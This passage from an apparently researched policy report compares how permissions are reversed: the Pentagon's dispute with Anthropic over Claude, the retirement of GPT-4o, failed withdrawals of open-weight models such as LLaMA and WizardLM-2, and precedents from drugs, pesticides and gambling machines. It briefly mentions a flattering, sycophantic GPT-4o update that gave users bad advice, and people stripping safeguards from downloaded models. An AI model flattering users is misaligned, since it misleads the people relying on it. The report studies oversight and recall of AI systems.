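A customer can also reverse its own decision to use a model. The US Defense Department had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, under terms that prohibited its use for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. In February 2026 the department wanted those limits removed, and Anthropic refused. According to Anthropic's later lawsuit, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, praised Claude as "exquisite" technology at a meeting on 24 February. On 27 February he announced on social media that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government can use to keep a supplier out of defence contracts. The formal designation followed on 3 March, according to Gulf Times.

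Hegseth's announcement gave the military up to six months to move to other products. The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February, one day after the announcement, and Fortune (2026) reported that the military used Claude to help process intelligence and targeting data. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026), Palantir's Maven software helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, according to *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026), though it isn't clear how much of Maven's work depended on it. The military kept using Claude just after its own leadership had declared the supplier a security risk, presumably because it could not replace the model in the middle of a war.

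Within a day of the government's move against Anthropic, OpenAI signed a contract with the department for AI services on classified systems. But engineers still have to adapt software built around the old model to the new one, then test whether the results are still good enough, and the standard ought to be high in targeting.

It is uncertain whether the military has finished removing Claude. The six-month transition period ended in late August. In June, Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon had "kicked" Anthropic "out of our building", but he was celebrating the export order, and the transition period had more than two months left. His remark is better evidence of his intentions than of what military computers were running.

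The courts have also reached different conclusions. Anthropic sued in a federal court in California on 9 March and brought a second case in an appeals court in Washington, DC, under a law on supply-chain risks in government purchasing (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*). In August the California court ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, and that ruling still stood in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

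The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The control that lets a developer withdraw a harmful model also lets it withdraw a model that a buyer depends on. Customers with critical systems may therefore prefer a model that nobody else can switch off, which is one attraction of open weights.

The designation's scope matters to other customers too. Hegseth said defence contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Fortune reported that most legal experts thought the statute did not support this. Anthropic said the formal designation covered only work on defence contracts.

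| Measurement | April 2025 update to GPT-4o | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Claude Fable 5 | Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to warning | 3 days, though some testers had doubts before launch | About 11 months, to the sycophancy episode | 2 days, to Amazon's report | No clear warning, since the dispute was about terms of use |
| Time to decision | Hours | 3 months to the first removal and 9 to the final one | 1 day | Not measurable |
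| Time to removal | About 24 hours | Immediate in 2025, 15 days in 2026 | Less than 7 hours | Up to 6 months allowed, with completion uncertain |
| What remained | The previous version | An older version for developers, and users' imitations | Older Claude models, then Fable 5 itself with stricter filters | Claude outside defence work, and any military systems not yet converted |
| Who paid | Users who received bad advice | Users who were attached to it or had built work around it | Anthropic and its customers | Anthropic, and the military units and contractors that had to switch |

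GPT-4o's warning and decision entries are the weakest in the table because OpenAI gave low use as the main reason for the final retirement, and the sycophantic version was no longer in service by then.

Removal took a day or less when the company running the servers wanted it or had to accept it, and months when the customer had built the model into its own systems. Control of the servers explains most of the difference in speed. Removal caused more disruption when people depended more on the model, so few people noticed the withdrawal of a five-day-old update, while thousands protested the removal of a 15-month-old model. Age is only a rough guide to dependence, since Legion claimed to have become dependent in three days.

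Control of the servers also makes a withdrawal easy to undo. OpenAI and Anthropic had kept their models' weights, so they were able to restore GPT-4o within days and Fable 5 within three weeks. The Michigan National Guard could not restore the armoured vehicles it had blown up. Officials and companies may take less care over decisions they can reverse with little trouble to themselves, and the August removal and the June order both look hasty now. Users had to adjust to both the withdrawal and the return of each model.

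## Open-weight models that developers tried to withdraw

Once someone downloads the weights of an open-weight model, its developer loses the kind of control that OpenAI and Anthropic kept over their models. Since 2023, Meta, a Microsoft research team and the image-generation company Runway have each tried to withdraw a model after other people had copied its weights.

### What a developer gives up at download

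The software that runs a model is separate from its weights and often free, so anyone with the weight file and enough computing power can use the model without contacting its developer. The largest of Microsoft's WizardLM-2 models has 141 billion weights, which take up about 280 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each.

Many developers publish their weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. As *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) explains, the site stores each model as a repository, a folder that keeps a history of its changes. Any user can duplicate a public repository under their own account, and the duplicate stays online even if the developer deletes the original. Users often copy other users' copies. For example, the files in dreamgen's *WizardLM-2-7B* came from another user's duplicate of Microsoft's model.

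People also build variants by training a model further on new examples or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. Microsoft's researchers made WizardLM-2 by further training a model from the French company Mistral. LM Studio Community's *WizardLM-2-7B-GGUF* contains the smallest WizardLM-2 in many compressed sizes, including one of only 1.6 gigabytes.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists what the developer of a hosted model can do after launch: update its safety filters, monitor how people use it, revoke a user's access or shut it down. None of these powers extends to a downloaded copy. A developer can still publish a corrected version, but, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, it cannot make anyone switch to it. People can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and hundreds of stripped versions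 of gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025, have since appeared, according to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

### LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, and only for non-commercial use. On 3 March someone shared the weights over BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers pass files directly to one another, and the link soon appeared on the forum 4chan. No company hosts files shared this way, so Meta had nobody to ask to delete the weights, and no website counted the downloads.

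Meta could still pursue copies on ordinary websites. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face to remove several, and Hugging Face did so. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site for sharing code, about a program that downloaded the weights. Meta named one repository in the notice but said that most of the copies other users had made of it were also infringing. GitHub disabled the whole network of 403 repositories the next day.

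Those takedowns were quick but removed only some of the easier ways to get the model. On 10 March, Georgi Gerganov had released llama.cpp, free software for running LLaMA on an ordinary computer. Researchers at Stanford University had also trained a chatbot, Alpaca, from one of the smaller LLaMA models, but they soon took its public demo offline because of its errors and rising costs.

In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), asked Meta what it had done to track LLaMA's spread and misuse. They wrote that Meta should have expected the leak because it had built so few protections into the release. That seems right, since any approved researcher could have passed on the file. Their evidence of harm was weaker. They thought it "easy to imagine" spammers and criminals adopting LLaMA, but the main use they cited was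 people automating conversations on the dating app Tinder.

Meta then stopped trying to limit access. On 18 July 2023, less than five months after the leak, it released Llama 2, which anyone could download and use for many commercial purposes. Meta had lost control over who used the first model through the leak, but it evidently didn't think wide access was dangerous enough to prevent with the second.

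### WizardLM-2, 2024

A team at Microsoft Research Asia released WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and deleted it within hours. The researchers said they had "accidentally missed" getting approval from Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board, according to a report in The Information that Slashdot quoted. Microsoft requires the board to approve every model before publication, and the board tests whether a model will do harmful things such as produce violent or disturbing content.

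By the time Microsoft deleted WizardLM 2, several people had downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The deletion drew attention to the copies. Reddit users who assumed the model must be toxic began asking for it, and more people made mirrors. A download link appeared on the WizardLM project's own Discord channel, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft's efforts to take down the unrefined WizardLM 2 go in vain*. The researchers promised to release the model again but gave no date.

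Microsoft also had a weaker legal claim than Meta. The model card published with WizardLM-2's weights gave its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone copy, modify and sell the work. Its text calls this permission irrevocable. Microsoft might have argued that researchers who skipped a mandatory approval had no authority to grant the licence. But anyone who copied the model could point to the licence, whereas people who shared LLaMA were plainly breaking Meta's terms.

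OctoAI, a company that sold access to models on its own servers, launched WizardLM-2 just before Microsoft withdrew it, and continued to offer it afterward. OctoAI then had a testing firm, Vijil, run a version of the missing toxicity test. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reports that the model passed at least 96 percent of the prompts in every category. The Mistral model it was built on passed 76 percent of the prompts meant to provoke insults.

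OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result. Its overall scores also look unreliable, because one comparison model's total is lower than its score in any single category. The category results still suggest that WizardLM-2 was not unusually toxic. This outcome was partly luck, since the copies would have been just as permanent if the test had found a serious danger.

WizardLM-2 is still in use. A Hugging Face copy of its largest version, alpindale's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, had 9,808 downloads in a month when checked in July 2026, more than two years after Microsoft deleted the original. The older WizardLM 13B V1.2, which the same team still offers on its official page, had 10,315 in a month at about the same time. Hugging Face counts requests for files, including automated ones, so these figures overstate the number of users. The two models also differ in size and age. Even so, the withdrawn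 model does not seem much less popular than the one its developers left in place.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024

Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images from text, in October 2022. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public discussion on the model's page, Hugging Face responded to a takedown request by marking the rights as disputed. It asked Runway and Stability AI, which had funded the model, to settle the matter publicly. Runway's page, *stable-diffusion-v1-5*, stayed up for almost two more years and had 11,100 likes by July 2024.

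Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024. Its reason is unclear, but IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that people had used this model in particular to make child sexual abuse images, which would be a strong reason to withdraw it. Deleting the page did little to stop this use because other copies of the model remained available.

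The deletion mostly inconvenienced software developers. Diffusers, a widely used library for running image models, looked up settings on Runway's page, so some programs stopped working. Nair, a developer of the library, said programs would still work for anyone with a saved copy of the page, and others could use a different repository. Mirrors replaced the original, and at least one, flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, was still online in August 2026. Commercial hosts also kept the model. In September 2025 DeepInfra's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* still offered it as the "most widely used version of Stable Diffusion".

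Download counts can't show the effect of Runway's decision, because Hugging Face counts downloads separately for each repository. When Runway deleted its repository, the main count ended and later downloads went to many separate mirrors.

| Measurement | LLaMA | WizardLM-2 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to warning | 7 days, from the announcement to the leak | Hours, to the discovery of the missed test | About 8 months at most, to the senators' letter, which also mentioned pornographic deepfakes made with Stable Diffusion |
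| Time to decision | 3 days, to the first takedown requests | Almost immediate | About 14 months, if misuse was the reason |
| Time to removal | A day for the 403 GitHub repositories, never for BitTorrent | Immediate on the official pages, never elsewhere | Immediate on Runway's page, never elsewhere |
| What remained | BitTorrent copies, and models built from LLaMA | Mirrors, compressed versions and commercial hosting | Mirrors, saved copies and commercial hosting |
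| Who paid | Meta, which lost control over access, and anyone harmed by misuse, which nobody has measured | Microsoft, whose safety rule had failed | Developers whose software relied on the page, and victims of abusive images |

Meta never gave the public permission to use LLaMA, so it was trying to enforce a limit, whereas Microsoft's researchers and Runway were withdrawing models they had offered to everyone.

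### Models that users uploaded again

A much larger set of takedowns gives a rough idea of how many deleted models return. Civitai is a site for sharing image-generation models, and many of its users made sexual images of real people without their consent. In May 2025, Civitai banned all models made to reproduce a real person's likeness, citing pressure from payment companies and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich, who had collected data from Civitai, found that the site deleted at least 50,000 such models.

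Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed their models. Users had already begun organising an archive, and the announcement sped up their work. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how a reporter used the researchers' list of deleted models to find more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, mostly under uninformative names. Like Facebook's year of warning to app developers, Civitai's notice gave people time to collect material before they lost access to it.

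About a tenth of the deleted models had therefore reappeared on one other site. The true share is higher, since people also keep private copies and use other sites. The ban still made the models harder to find, because searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not have turned up these copies. People had to know about a separate index that the archivists had built.

Hugging Face could have removed the copies more easily than Meta could have removed LLaMA from BitTorrent. Civitai had recorded a digital fingerprint of every file, which could be used to identify exact copies. But Hugging Face's rules did not clearly forbid models of real people, and the company did not respond to the reporter's questions.

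### Whether a developer can recall every copy

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that after a public release nobody can carry out a "wholesale rollback of all existing copies". The attempts by Meta, Microsoft's researchers and Runway are all consistent with this. The WizardLM-2 case is the strongest evidence, because the developers tried to withdraw the model within hours and still failed.

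However, many people wanted these models, and a failed withdrawal is easier to notice than a successful one. Someone who deletes an obscure model before anyone has downloaded it has recalled it completely. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that 95 of 52,227 repositories, or 0.2 percent, became inaccessible during the study. This shows that models sometimes disappear quietly, but it is not a rate of successful withdrawal, because some owners may only have renamed their repositories and the study did not look for surviving copies.

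Even after withdrawing a model, the developer cannot confirm that nobody kept a copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tools to trace the origin of harmful models in circulation. Such tools could help hosts and investigators, but they would not reach a model running on a private machine. Stocks of a cancelled pesticide eventually run out, but people can use and copy a weight file indefinitely.

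### How much delisting and replacement reduce use

A developer that cannot recall every copy of a model may still be able to reduce how many people use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal from the main hosting sites as a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but not for motivated ones. This is plausible, and the Civitai case supports it, but no one seems to have published measurements of a model's total use before and after its delisting.

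Hardware costs suggest that delisting would have the most effect on the largest models. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running Llama 3.1 405B, one of Meta's largest open-weight models, takes at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors. On the paper's assumptions, a version of the largest WizardLM-2 stored at one byte per number would need about 170 gigabytes of memory, or three processors costing $75,000 in total. Few individuals would pay that, so most people use such a model through a company that hosts it, which can monitor and block its customers much as the developer of a hosted model can.

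If every commercial host dropped a very large model, its use would probably fall steeply. The hosts of WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 did not all drop them, and the developers' decisions to withdraw the models did not require them to. In May 2026 OpenRouter still sold access to *WizardLM-2 8x22B* under Microsoft's name, at $0.62 per million tokens (the pieces of words that models process).

Cloud companies that rent out machines have less control than hosts that offer a named model, because they can't easily see what a customer runs. An app store can remove an app built on a model, but the same model may run on a website or in a program that people install themselves. Most of these controls don't work on small models, since a 1.6-gigabyte model runs on an ordinary laptop.

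Newer models may have reduced the use of old ones more than any takedown has. WizardLM-2's developers claimed that it beat every existing open-source model, but by May 2026 it ranked 240th in weekly use on OpenRouter. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is several generations out of date, according to ZXC172's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, but people were still maintaining copies of it.

A lower ranking or a missing web page does not reverse a model's release in practice, because copies remain and some people still use them. The value of a partial reduction in use depends on the harm. Fewer casual users would probably mean fewer deepfakes, since many of the people who make them have little skill or patience. But even a 99 percent drop in use might do little to prevent a harm that needs only one determined user, such as a serious cyberattack carried out with the model's help.

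Replacement may also fail to remove the danger. Users usually move to a newer model because it is more capable, and if its weights are also public, it may be able to do whatever made the old one dangerous. Replacement helps when the fault was specific to the old model, such as a tendency to insult people or a flaw that attackers could exploit, and even then only for users who choose to switch.

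## What made permissions reversible across the cases

South Carolina removed more than 22,000 gambling machines from its shops in about a year. Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 within hours of releasing it but never recovered the copies people had already downloaded. The table compares eleven of the main cases.

| Case | Time to warning | Time to decision | Time to removal | What remained | Who paid |
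|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina video poker | At most 12 years | About a year | A year and 7 days | Look-alike devices | Machine owners, shopkeepers, workers |
| Norway's slot machines | About a decade | A few years at most | 4 years | Fewer, state-run machines | Private operators, charities |
| Vioxx | 18 months | 3 years 10 months | Almost immediate | Pills in homes | Patients, Merck |
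| Makena | 8 years | 4 years 1 month | Almost immediate | No approved version | Patients and insurers, then manufacturers |
| Dicamba over growing crops | Under a year | About 3 years | 8 weeks in 2020, nearly 6 months in 2024 | Stocks, tolerant seed, then a new approval | Farmers with damaged crops, growers who had bought the seed |
| Facebook friends' data | About 2½ years | 4 years 4 months | A year for most apps | Copies of the data, and models built from it | Users, Facebook |
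| Cruise | About 14 months | About 2 months | Immediate in California | Testing with safety drivers | The injured woman, staff, GM |
| Waymo on freeways | About 5 months | 7 months | The same day | City service | Waymo, passengers |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | About 11 months | 9 months to the final one | 15 days | An older version for developers | Attached or dependent users |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 days | 1 day | Under 7 hours | Older models, then Fable 5 with stricter filters | Anthropic, its customers |
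| WizardLM-2 | Hours | Almost immediate | Never, beyond the official pages | Mirrors and variants | Microsoft |

In the drug cases, regulators and companies spent years deciding whether to withdraw a product and almost no time removing it. An earlier warning might not have sped up the decision, because faster reports of harm did not lead to faster action in the withdrawals that Onakpoya and colleagues collected.

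### Why the reversal rates cannot be averaged

In *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation*, Cropper, Evans and colleagues (1992) examined the 19 food pesticides that had caused cancer in laboratory animals and for which the EPA completed a special review between 1975 and 1989. Farmers used these pesticides in 245 combinations of pesticide and crop, and the EPA cancelled 39 percent of those uses.

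| Permissions counted | Followed for | Share that ended |
|---|---|---|
| American executive orders, 1937–2021 | Up to 84 years | 26%, or 11% in the next presidential term |
| State ballot measures that narrowly passed | A century | A little over 20% |
| State laws allowing sports betting since 2018 | Up to 8 years | None |
| New drugs, Canada, 1990–2009 | 3 to 23 years | 4.2% |
| Cancer uses with accelerated approval, US, 1992–2022 | Up to 32 years | 18% |
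| Old pesticide substances, EU, 1993–2009 | 16 years | 74%, including 7% that officials rejected |
| Farm pesticide substances, US, since 1970 | Up to 48 years | 26%, including 7% that officials cancelled |
| Food uses of 19 suspect pesticides, US, 1975–1989 | One review each | 39% |

An average of these figures would mean very little, partly because the researchers counted different things. In the pesticide study, the rate depends heavily on the unit. The study's rate is 39 percent when counted by use, but a single fungicide, captan, accounts for 44 of the 96 cancelled uses. When counted by pesticide, four of the 19 (21 percent) lost every food use under review and nine (47 percent) lost at least one.

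The starting points also differ, since the EPA already suspected all 19 of those pesticides, whereas the Canadian figure covers every new drug. Most of the European pesticides disappeared because companies chose not to defend them. Eight years is too short to say much about sports betting laws. A forecaster would do better to use the row most like the new permission, in the evidence behind it and the body that can withdraw it, than to combine all the rows. None of the rows covers AI models, because nobody seems to have followed a fixed set of releases and counted how many the developers later withdrew.

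### Who has to act

The two pesticide systems give the best evidence that the default matters. Officials rejected about the same share of pesticides in both, but the share that left the market was nearly three times as large in Europe.

The American default also protected products that nobody had rechecked. According to GAO, the EPA had reregistered two of 19,000 older pesticide products by March 1992, after about 20 years of collecting data on them. Congress had tried to speed this up. Under EPA's *FIFRA Amendments of 1988* (1988), companies had three months to say whether they wanted to keep a registration, and cancellation was the default if they did not.

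Dicamba is the awkward case, because its expiry dates achieved little. Default expiry seems to remove products that their makers do not value enough to defend, but it is much less effective at removing a profitable product that the regulator wants to keep.

### Age and money

Congress is most likely to repeal a law in its first ten years, and GPT-4o's users protested much more over losing a 15-month-old model than over losing a five-day-old update. Medicines fit this pattern less well. Onakpoya and colleagues found that withdrawn drugs launched after 1960 had a median of ten years between launch and first withdrawal, and a quarter had lasted 19 years or more. These figures leave out the drugs that survived, so they cannot show whether the risk of withdrawal falls with age, but they show that a long time on the market is not much protection. Age probably matters because people build on a permission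 over time, but doctors can often replace an old drug by prescribing another.

When the revenue from a permission is concentrated among a few holders, they have a reason to organise. In an example from Cropper and colleagues, a ban that cost corn growers 0.1 percent of their revenue would cause a far larger total loss than one that halved mango production, but each of the few mango growers would lose much more.

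Resources' summary of the same study, *An Analysis of EPA Pesticide Regulation*, estimates how much organised groups influenced the EPA's decisions. Comments from growers' organisations lowered the chance of the EPA cancelling a pesticide use by 27 percentage points, and comments from environmental groups raised it by 49 points. These estimates account for health risks and expected losses, but they may exaggerate the effect of commenting, because groups seem to have commented when they expected a sympathetic hearing. Half of the growers' comments came during the two years when Anne Burford, a Reagan appointee whom environmentalists distrusted, ran the agency. Environmental groups commented on none of the 75 decisions that the EPA proposed under her.

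South Carolina's gambling machine owners had about $700 million a year in revenue to defend. They helped defeat a governor, but lost all of that revenue within two years. Churches and the families of addicted gamblers had organised against them. Concentrated revenue makes a permission holder more likely to fight, but it doesn't determine who wins.

### Substitutes

The clearest evidence that substitutes matter comes from Sri Lanka, where farmers had them during the phased pesticide bans but not during the overnight import ban. American decisions also support this. In 35 percent of the cases that Cropper and colleagues studied, the EPA expected negligible losses for growers because they could use other pesticides instead. Each additional $1 million of expected first-year losses lowered the chance of cancellation by about one percentage point. The largest expected loss was $227 million, from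 banning the weedkiller alachlor on corn, and the EPA let farmers keep using it.

A substitute makes a reversal easier for users, but when a company wants to withdraw a permission, the lack of a substitute can make the reversal easier to impose. Reddit probably succeeded with its charges where Wizards and Unity failed because Reddit's users had nowhere comparable to go.

### Control of the copies

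To reverse a permission, an authority needs to be able to locate the copies of the technology, whether or not it owns them. Waymo could withdraw its own cars from freeways in a day. South Carolina owned none of the poker machines there but still got rid of them, because they were heavy and had to stand where customers, and therefore the police, could find them. Microsoft could not recall WizardLM-2, because someone can run a copied model on a computer at home.

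Even then, people may build something similar. South Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2025) reports that the state's appeals court was still ruling on such devices 25 years after the ban. A lower court had asked only whether a machine called Dragon's Ascent was a game of skill or of chance. The appeals court held that a game of skill can also be a gambling device, and it reinstated a magistrate's finding against the machine.

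National borders also limit control. Onakpoya and colleagues traced 95 drugs after reported deaths and found that 16 stayed on sale in some countries although at least two other countries had withdrawn them.

### Legal claims

A legal claim can clearly buy time, as it did for Makena's manufacturer and Norway's slot machine operators.

It is less clear whether a legal claim can stop a reversal. Germany decided in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, to close its nuclear power stations, and the companies that ran them sued. According to DW's *German utilities win nuclear dispute*, the Federal Constitutional Court found that the law restricted the companies' property rights but did not amount to expropriation. The German federal government's *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power* explains that the companies were entitled to compensation, but that the court declared the closure itself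 permissible. The Open Game License may be an exception, but customers' anger probably did more than the licence's wording to make Wizards retreat.

### What predicts a reversal and what keeps it cheap

The default, the strength of organised groups and the quality of the original evidence mostly affect whether a reversal happens. Tibau and colleagues scored the early trials behind accelerated approvals of cancer drugs and found that the odds of withdrawal were 4.6 times as high for uses with little measured benefit. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 14.3.

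Control of the copies and the amount people have built on the permission mostly affect the cost of a reversal. Substitutes affect both its cost and its likelihood, because a regulator is more willing to ban what users can replace. Legal claims mainly affect how long a reversal takes and who pays for it.

Reversing a permission can have serious drawbacks even when regulators do it often. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated that 178,708 people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, received a cancer drug for a use that had accelerated approval at the time. Of these, 30,374 (17 percent) took a drug for a use that later lost its approval. Sri Lanka's import ban was also easy to order but very hard to live with.

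Publishing a negative trial can reduce a drug's use before regulators formally withdraw its approval. In the five cancers that *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* covers, drugs that later lost approval made up 35.5 percent of new treatments before the trial results and 15.7 percent afterwards. Newer treatments may explain part of the fall, but a regulator who can't act quickly can probably still do some good by publishing the evidence.

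### What the choice of cases can hide

The eleven cases in the comparison include far more permissions that ended in a scandal or a lawsuit than a random draw would, because people remember those. The cases therefore probably make reversals look more dramatic and costly than they usually are. Companies dropped hundreds of European pesticides, for example, with little fuss.

The eleven cases also include only permissions that somebody tried to withdraw. They cannot show on their own what predicts a reversal, because permissions that survived may have had the same features. Oregon and Montana allowed gambling machines in bars and kept them when South Carolina banned its own. Both states' treasuries took a larger share of players' losses than South Carolina's did, which fits the idea that public revenue makes a permission harder to withdraw, but three states are too few to test it.

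The studies of accelerated approvals and of the 245 pesticide uses deserve more weight than the individual cases, because they include permissions that regulators left in place. They support the findings on organised groups, expected losses and early evidence, though the pesticide study began with products already under suspicion. The findings on control of the copies and on legal claims rest on cases alone. The finding on copies is more trustworthy because its mechanism is simple.

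### Whether a low reversal rate means good decisions

A regulator that approves only good products will rarely have to withdraw one, so a low reversal rate could reflect success. Some of the evidence supports this. Drugs with stronger early results kept their approval more often, and about 80 percent of the patients in Naci and colleagues' study took drugs for uses that the FDA later confirmed.

But surviving review is a weak test. Only 45 percent of those patients took a drug for a use with a proven survival benefit, so many of the confirmed uses had no proven survival benefit. Some drugs also keep their approval without being tested on time. Among American cancer approvals based on trials with no comparison group, Du and colleagues found 67 still awaiting confirmation, of which 18 had missed their deadline.

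Canada's steady 4.2 percent withdrawal rate is just as ambiguous. Lexchin notes that reports of adverse reactions rose by 799 percent between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions rose by 107 percent. If doctors and officials had become better at noticing harm, the share of drugs withdrawn should have risen, unless the approvals themselves had improved. The share stayed flat, and Lexchin suggests that reviews before approval may instead have become less strict, or that regulators may not have become better at finding harm. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

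Independent reviewers provide another check on permissions. *Canadian status of "not acceptable" drugs as evaluated by Prescrire* reports that Health Canada had approved 70 of the 99 drug uses that Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, judged "not acceptable". Prescrire may be too strict, but with this much disagreement, a low withdrawal rate is hard to treat as proof of good decisions. Reversal rates are informative only if someone also tests the permissions that stay in force.

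### Whether revocable permissions deter investment

Companies may not build something if a government can take away the right to sell it. The best evidence comes from renewable energy, where several governments changed their support for projects that investors had already built. *The impact of subsidy retraction on European renewable energy investments* (Sendstad, Hagspiel and colleagues, 2021) compared EU countries that cut subsidies retroactively with countries that did not, from 2000 to 2017. After such a cut, the investment rate fell by about 45 percent for solar power and 16 percent for onshore wind.

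Reversing one policy can also discourage investment that depends on another. *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (Fabrizio, 2013) found that American companies built less renewable capacity in states that had previously passed and then repealed laws to restructure the electricity industry. Those laws were separate from the states' renewable energy policies, so investors seem to have treated the repeal as a sign that the state might reverse other policies too. Holburn (2012) contrasts Texas with Ontario. Texas wrote its renewable energy target into a statute, which survived more than 25 bills to change or repeal it. In Ontario, successive ministers changed direction by issuing directives. Investment there fell short, and energy companies named unstable policy as a major reason.

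These studies cover subsidies, which are promises of money and differ from the right to sell a product. Wind farms are also an extreme kind of investment, because the owner pays nearly everything at the start and cannot move them. In other industries, companies have invested heavily under permissions that a regulator could withdraw. GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, which could operate only while California let it. Drug companies had won 200 accelerated approvals for cancer uses by August 2024, although the FDA can withdraw any of them if the drug fails. A revocable permission is worth less than a permanent one, but companies still prefer it to waiting years for a decision.

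The energy studies also suggest that much of the harm comes from surprise. An expiry date known in advance has a different effect. The US tax credit for wind power ran in short periods and sometimes lapsed, and Chen found that investors hurried to finish projects before each deadline. Clean power arrived sooner, but some companies built before better turbines were available.

### Compensation and notice

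A government can reassure investors by promising to pay them if it changes its mind. Germany's four nuclear companies received €2.4 billion in a 2021 settlement, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is about an eighth of the €19 billion they had claimed in damages.

South Carolina relied on notice and paid nothing. Machine owners asked for compensation for their machines, businesses and premises, and the South Carolina Supreme Court refused all three in *Westside Quik Shop, Inc. v. Stewart* (2000), reasoning that the owners had had more than eight months to sell the machines in other states. Warren Holliday, who owned 532 machines that had cost about $7,000 each, said that nobody elsewhere could use them because they met South Carolina's specifications. A federal appeals court rejected his claim in 2007, writing of gambling law that "prudent investors understand the risk"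 (FindLaw's *Holliday Amusement Company of Charleston, Incorporated v. South Carolina*). If he was right, the notice helped him little, because notice helps only owners who can sell or reuse what they have.

The source of compensation also affects how easily a permission can be reversed. Until 1988 the EPA had to reimburse anyone who held stocks of a pesticide that it had suspended and cancelled, and to dispose of the stocks at public expense. A ban could therefore cost the agency money it needed for other work. The 1988 amendments moved the payments to a Treasury fund and ended the automatic right to them for everyone except end users such as farmers. Sellers had to refund their buyers unless they had given them written notice that they would not. Under the U.S. Code's *Indemnities* section, the right to payment arises only if the EPA suspends a pesticide before cancelling it, so an ordinary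 cancellation does not require payment.

Compensating users but not makers seems right. A farmer who bought a legal product usually had no way to know that it was dangerous, while its maker ran the tests and took the profit. Full compensation for makers would also encourage investment in doubtful products, because the public would bear the loss. A phase-out is cheaper for the government, but the harm continues until the phase-out ends. It suits cases where the harm is mild or slow, unlike that of aldicarb, which the EPA allowed for up to eight more years after finding a risk to infants.

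### How far the explanations carry over to AI

Control of the copies applies to AI almost unchanged, and the difference between hosted and open-weight models is sharper than any between two medicines. The effect of defaults carries over less well because the usual approval periods are too long. An EU pesticide approval lasts ten years, whereas OpenAI retired GPT-4o after 21 months. A ten-year expiry date would almost never take effect, since companies replace their models for commercial reasons long before then.

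The age of a permission also needs a shorter scale for AI, because people can come to depend on a model within months. Reversal can still be disruptive after a short interval, because one provider can reach so many people at once. OpenAI's flattering update lasted about five days but could have reached more people than Vioxx did in five years, though with much milder effects on most of them.

How concentrated revenue affects reversibility is largely untested, because the two models that the US government made Anthropic switch off were only three days old. Nobody yet knows how a government would fare if it tried to switch off a model that large businesses had relied on for a year. Legal claims are also uncertain for hosted models, because customers' rights depend on contracts that courts have hardly examined. For open weights, a licence can give users a permission that its text calls irrevocable,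 as WizardLM-2's does.

Most AI customers can switch to an older model or a competitor's, though those with complex systems may need much longer than others, as the Pentagon's six-month transition shows. But a substitute may carry the same danger, as Anthropic's own tests suggested for Fable 5. If that result holds more widely, withdrawing a single model will often cause its users little disruption but also do little to reduce the harm.

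## How to deploy an AI system so that it can be withdrawn

The provider of a hosted model can switch it off within hours, so a quick withdrawal depends mostly on noticing the harm and deciding what to do. A developer can prepare for both before launch, when nobody relies on the system yet.

The first detailed proposal for deploying AI systems so that they can be withdrawn seems to be *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It adapts the methods that companies use to respond to cyberattacks. It argues that tests before launch cannot find every danger, partly because users keep finding ways to make a released model more capable, for example by connecting it to other software. It covers only hosted models and describes five kinds of correction: restricting certain users, limiting how much people can use the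 model, removing features, prohibiting some uses, and shutting the model down. The paper relies mostly on invented scenarios, but real reversals support much of its advice and suggest some additions.

### An expiry date and written triggers

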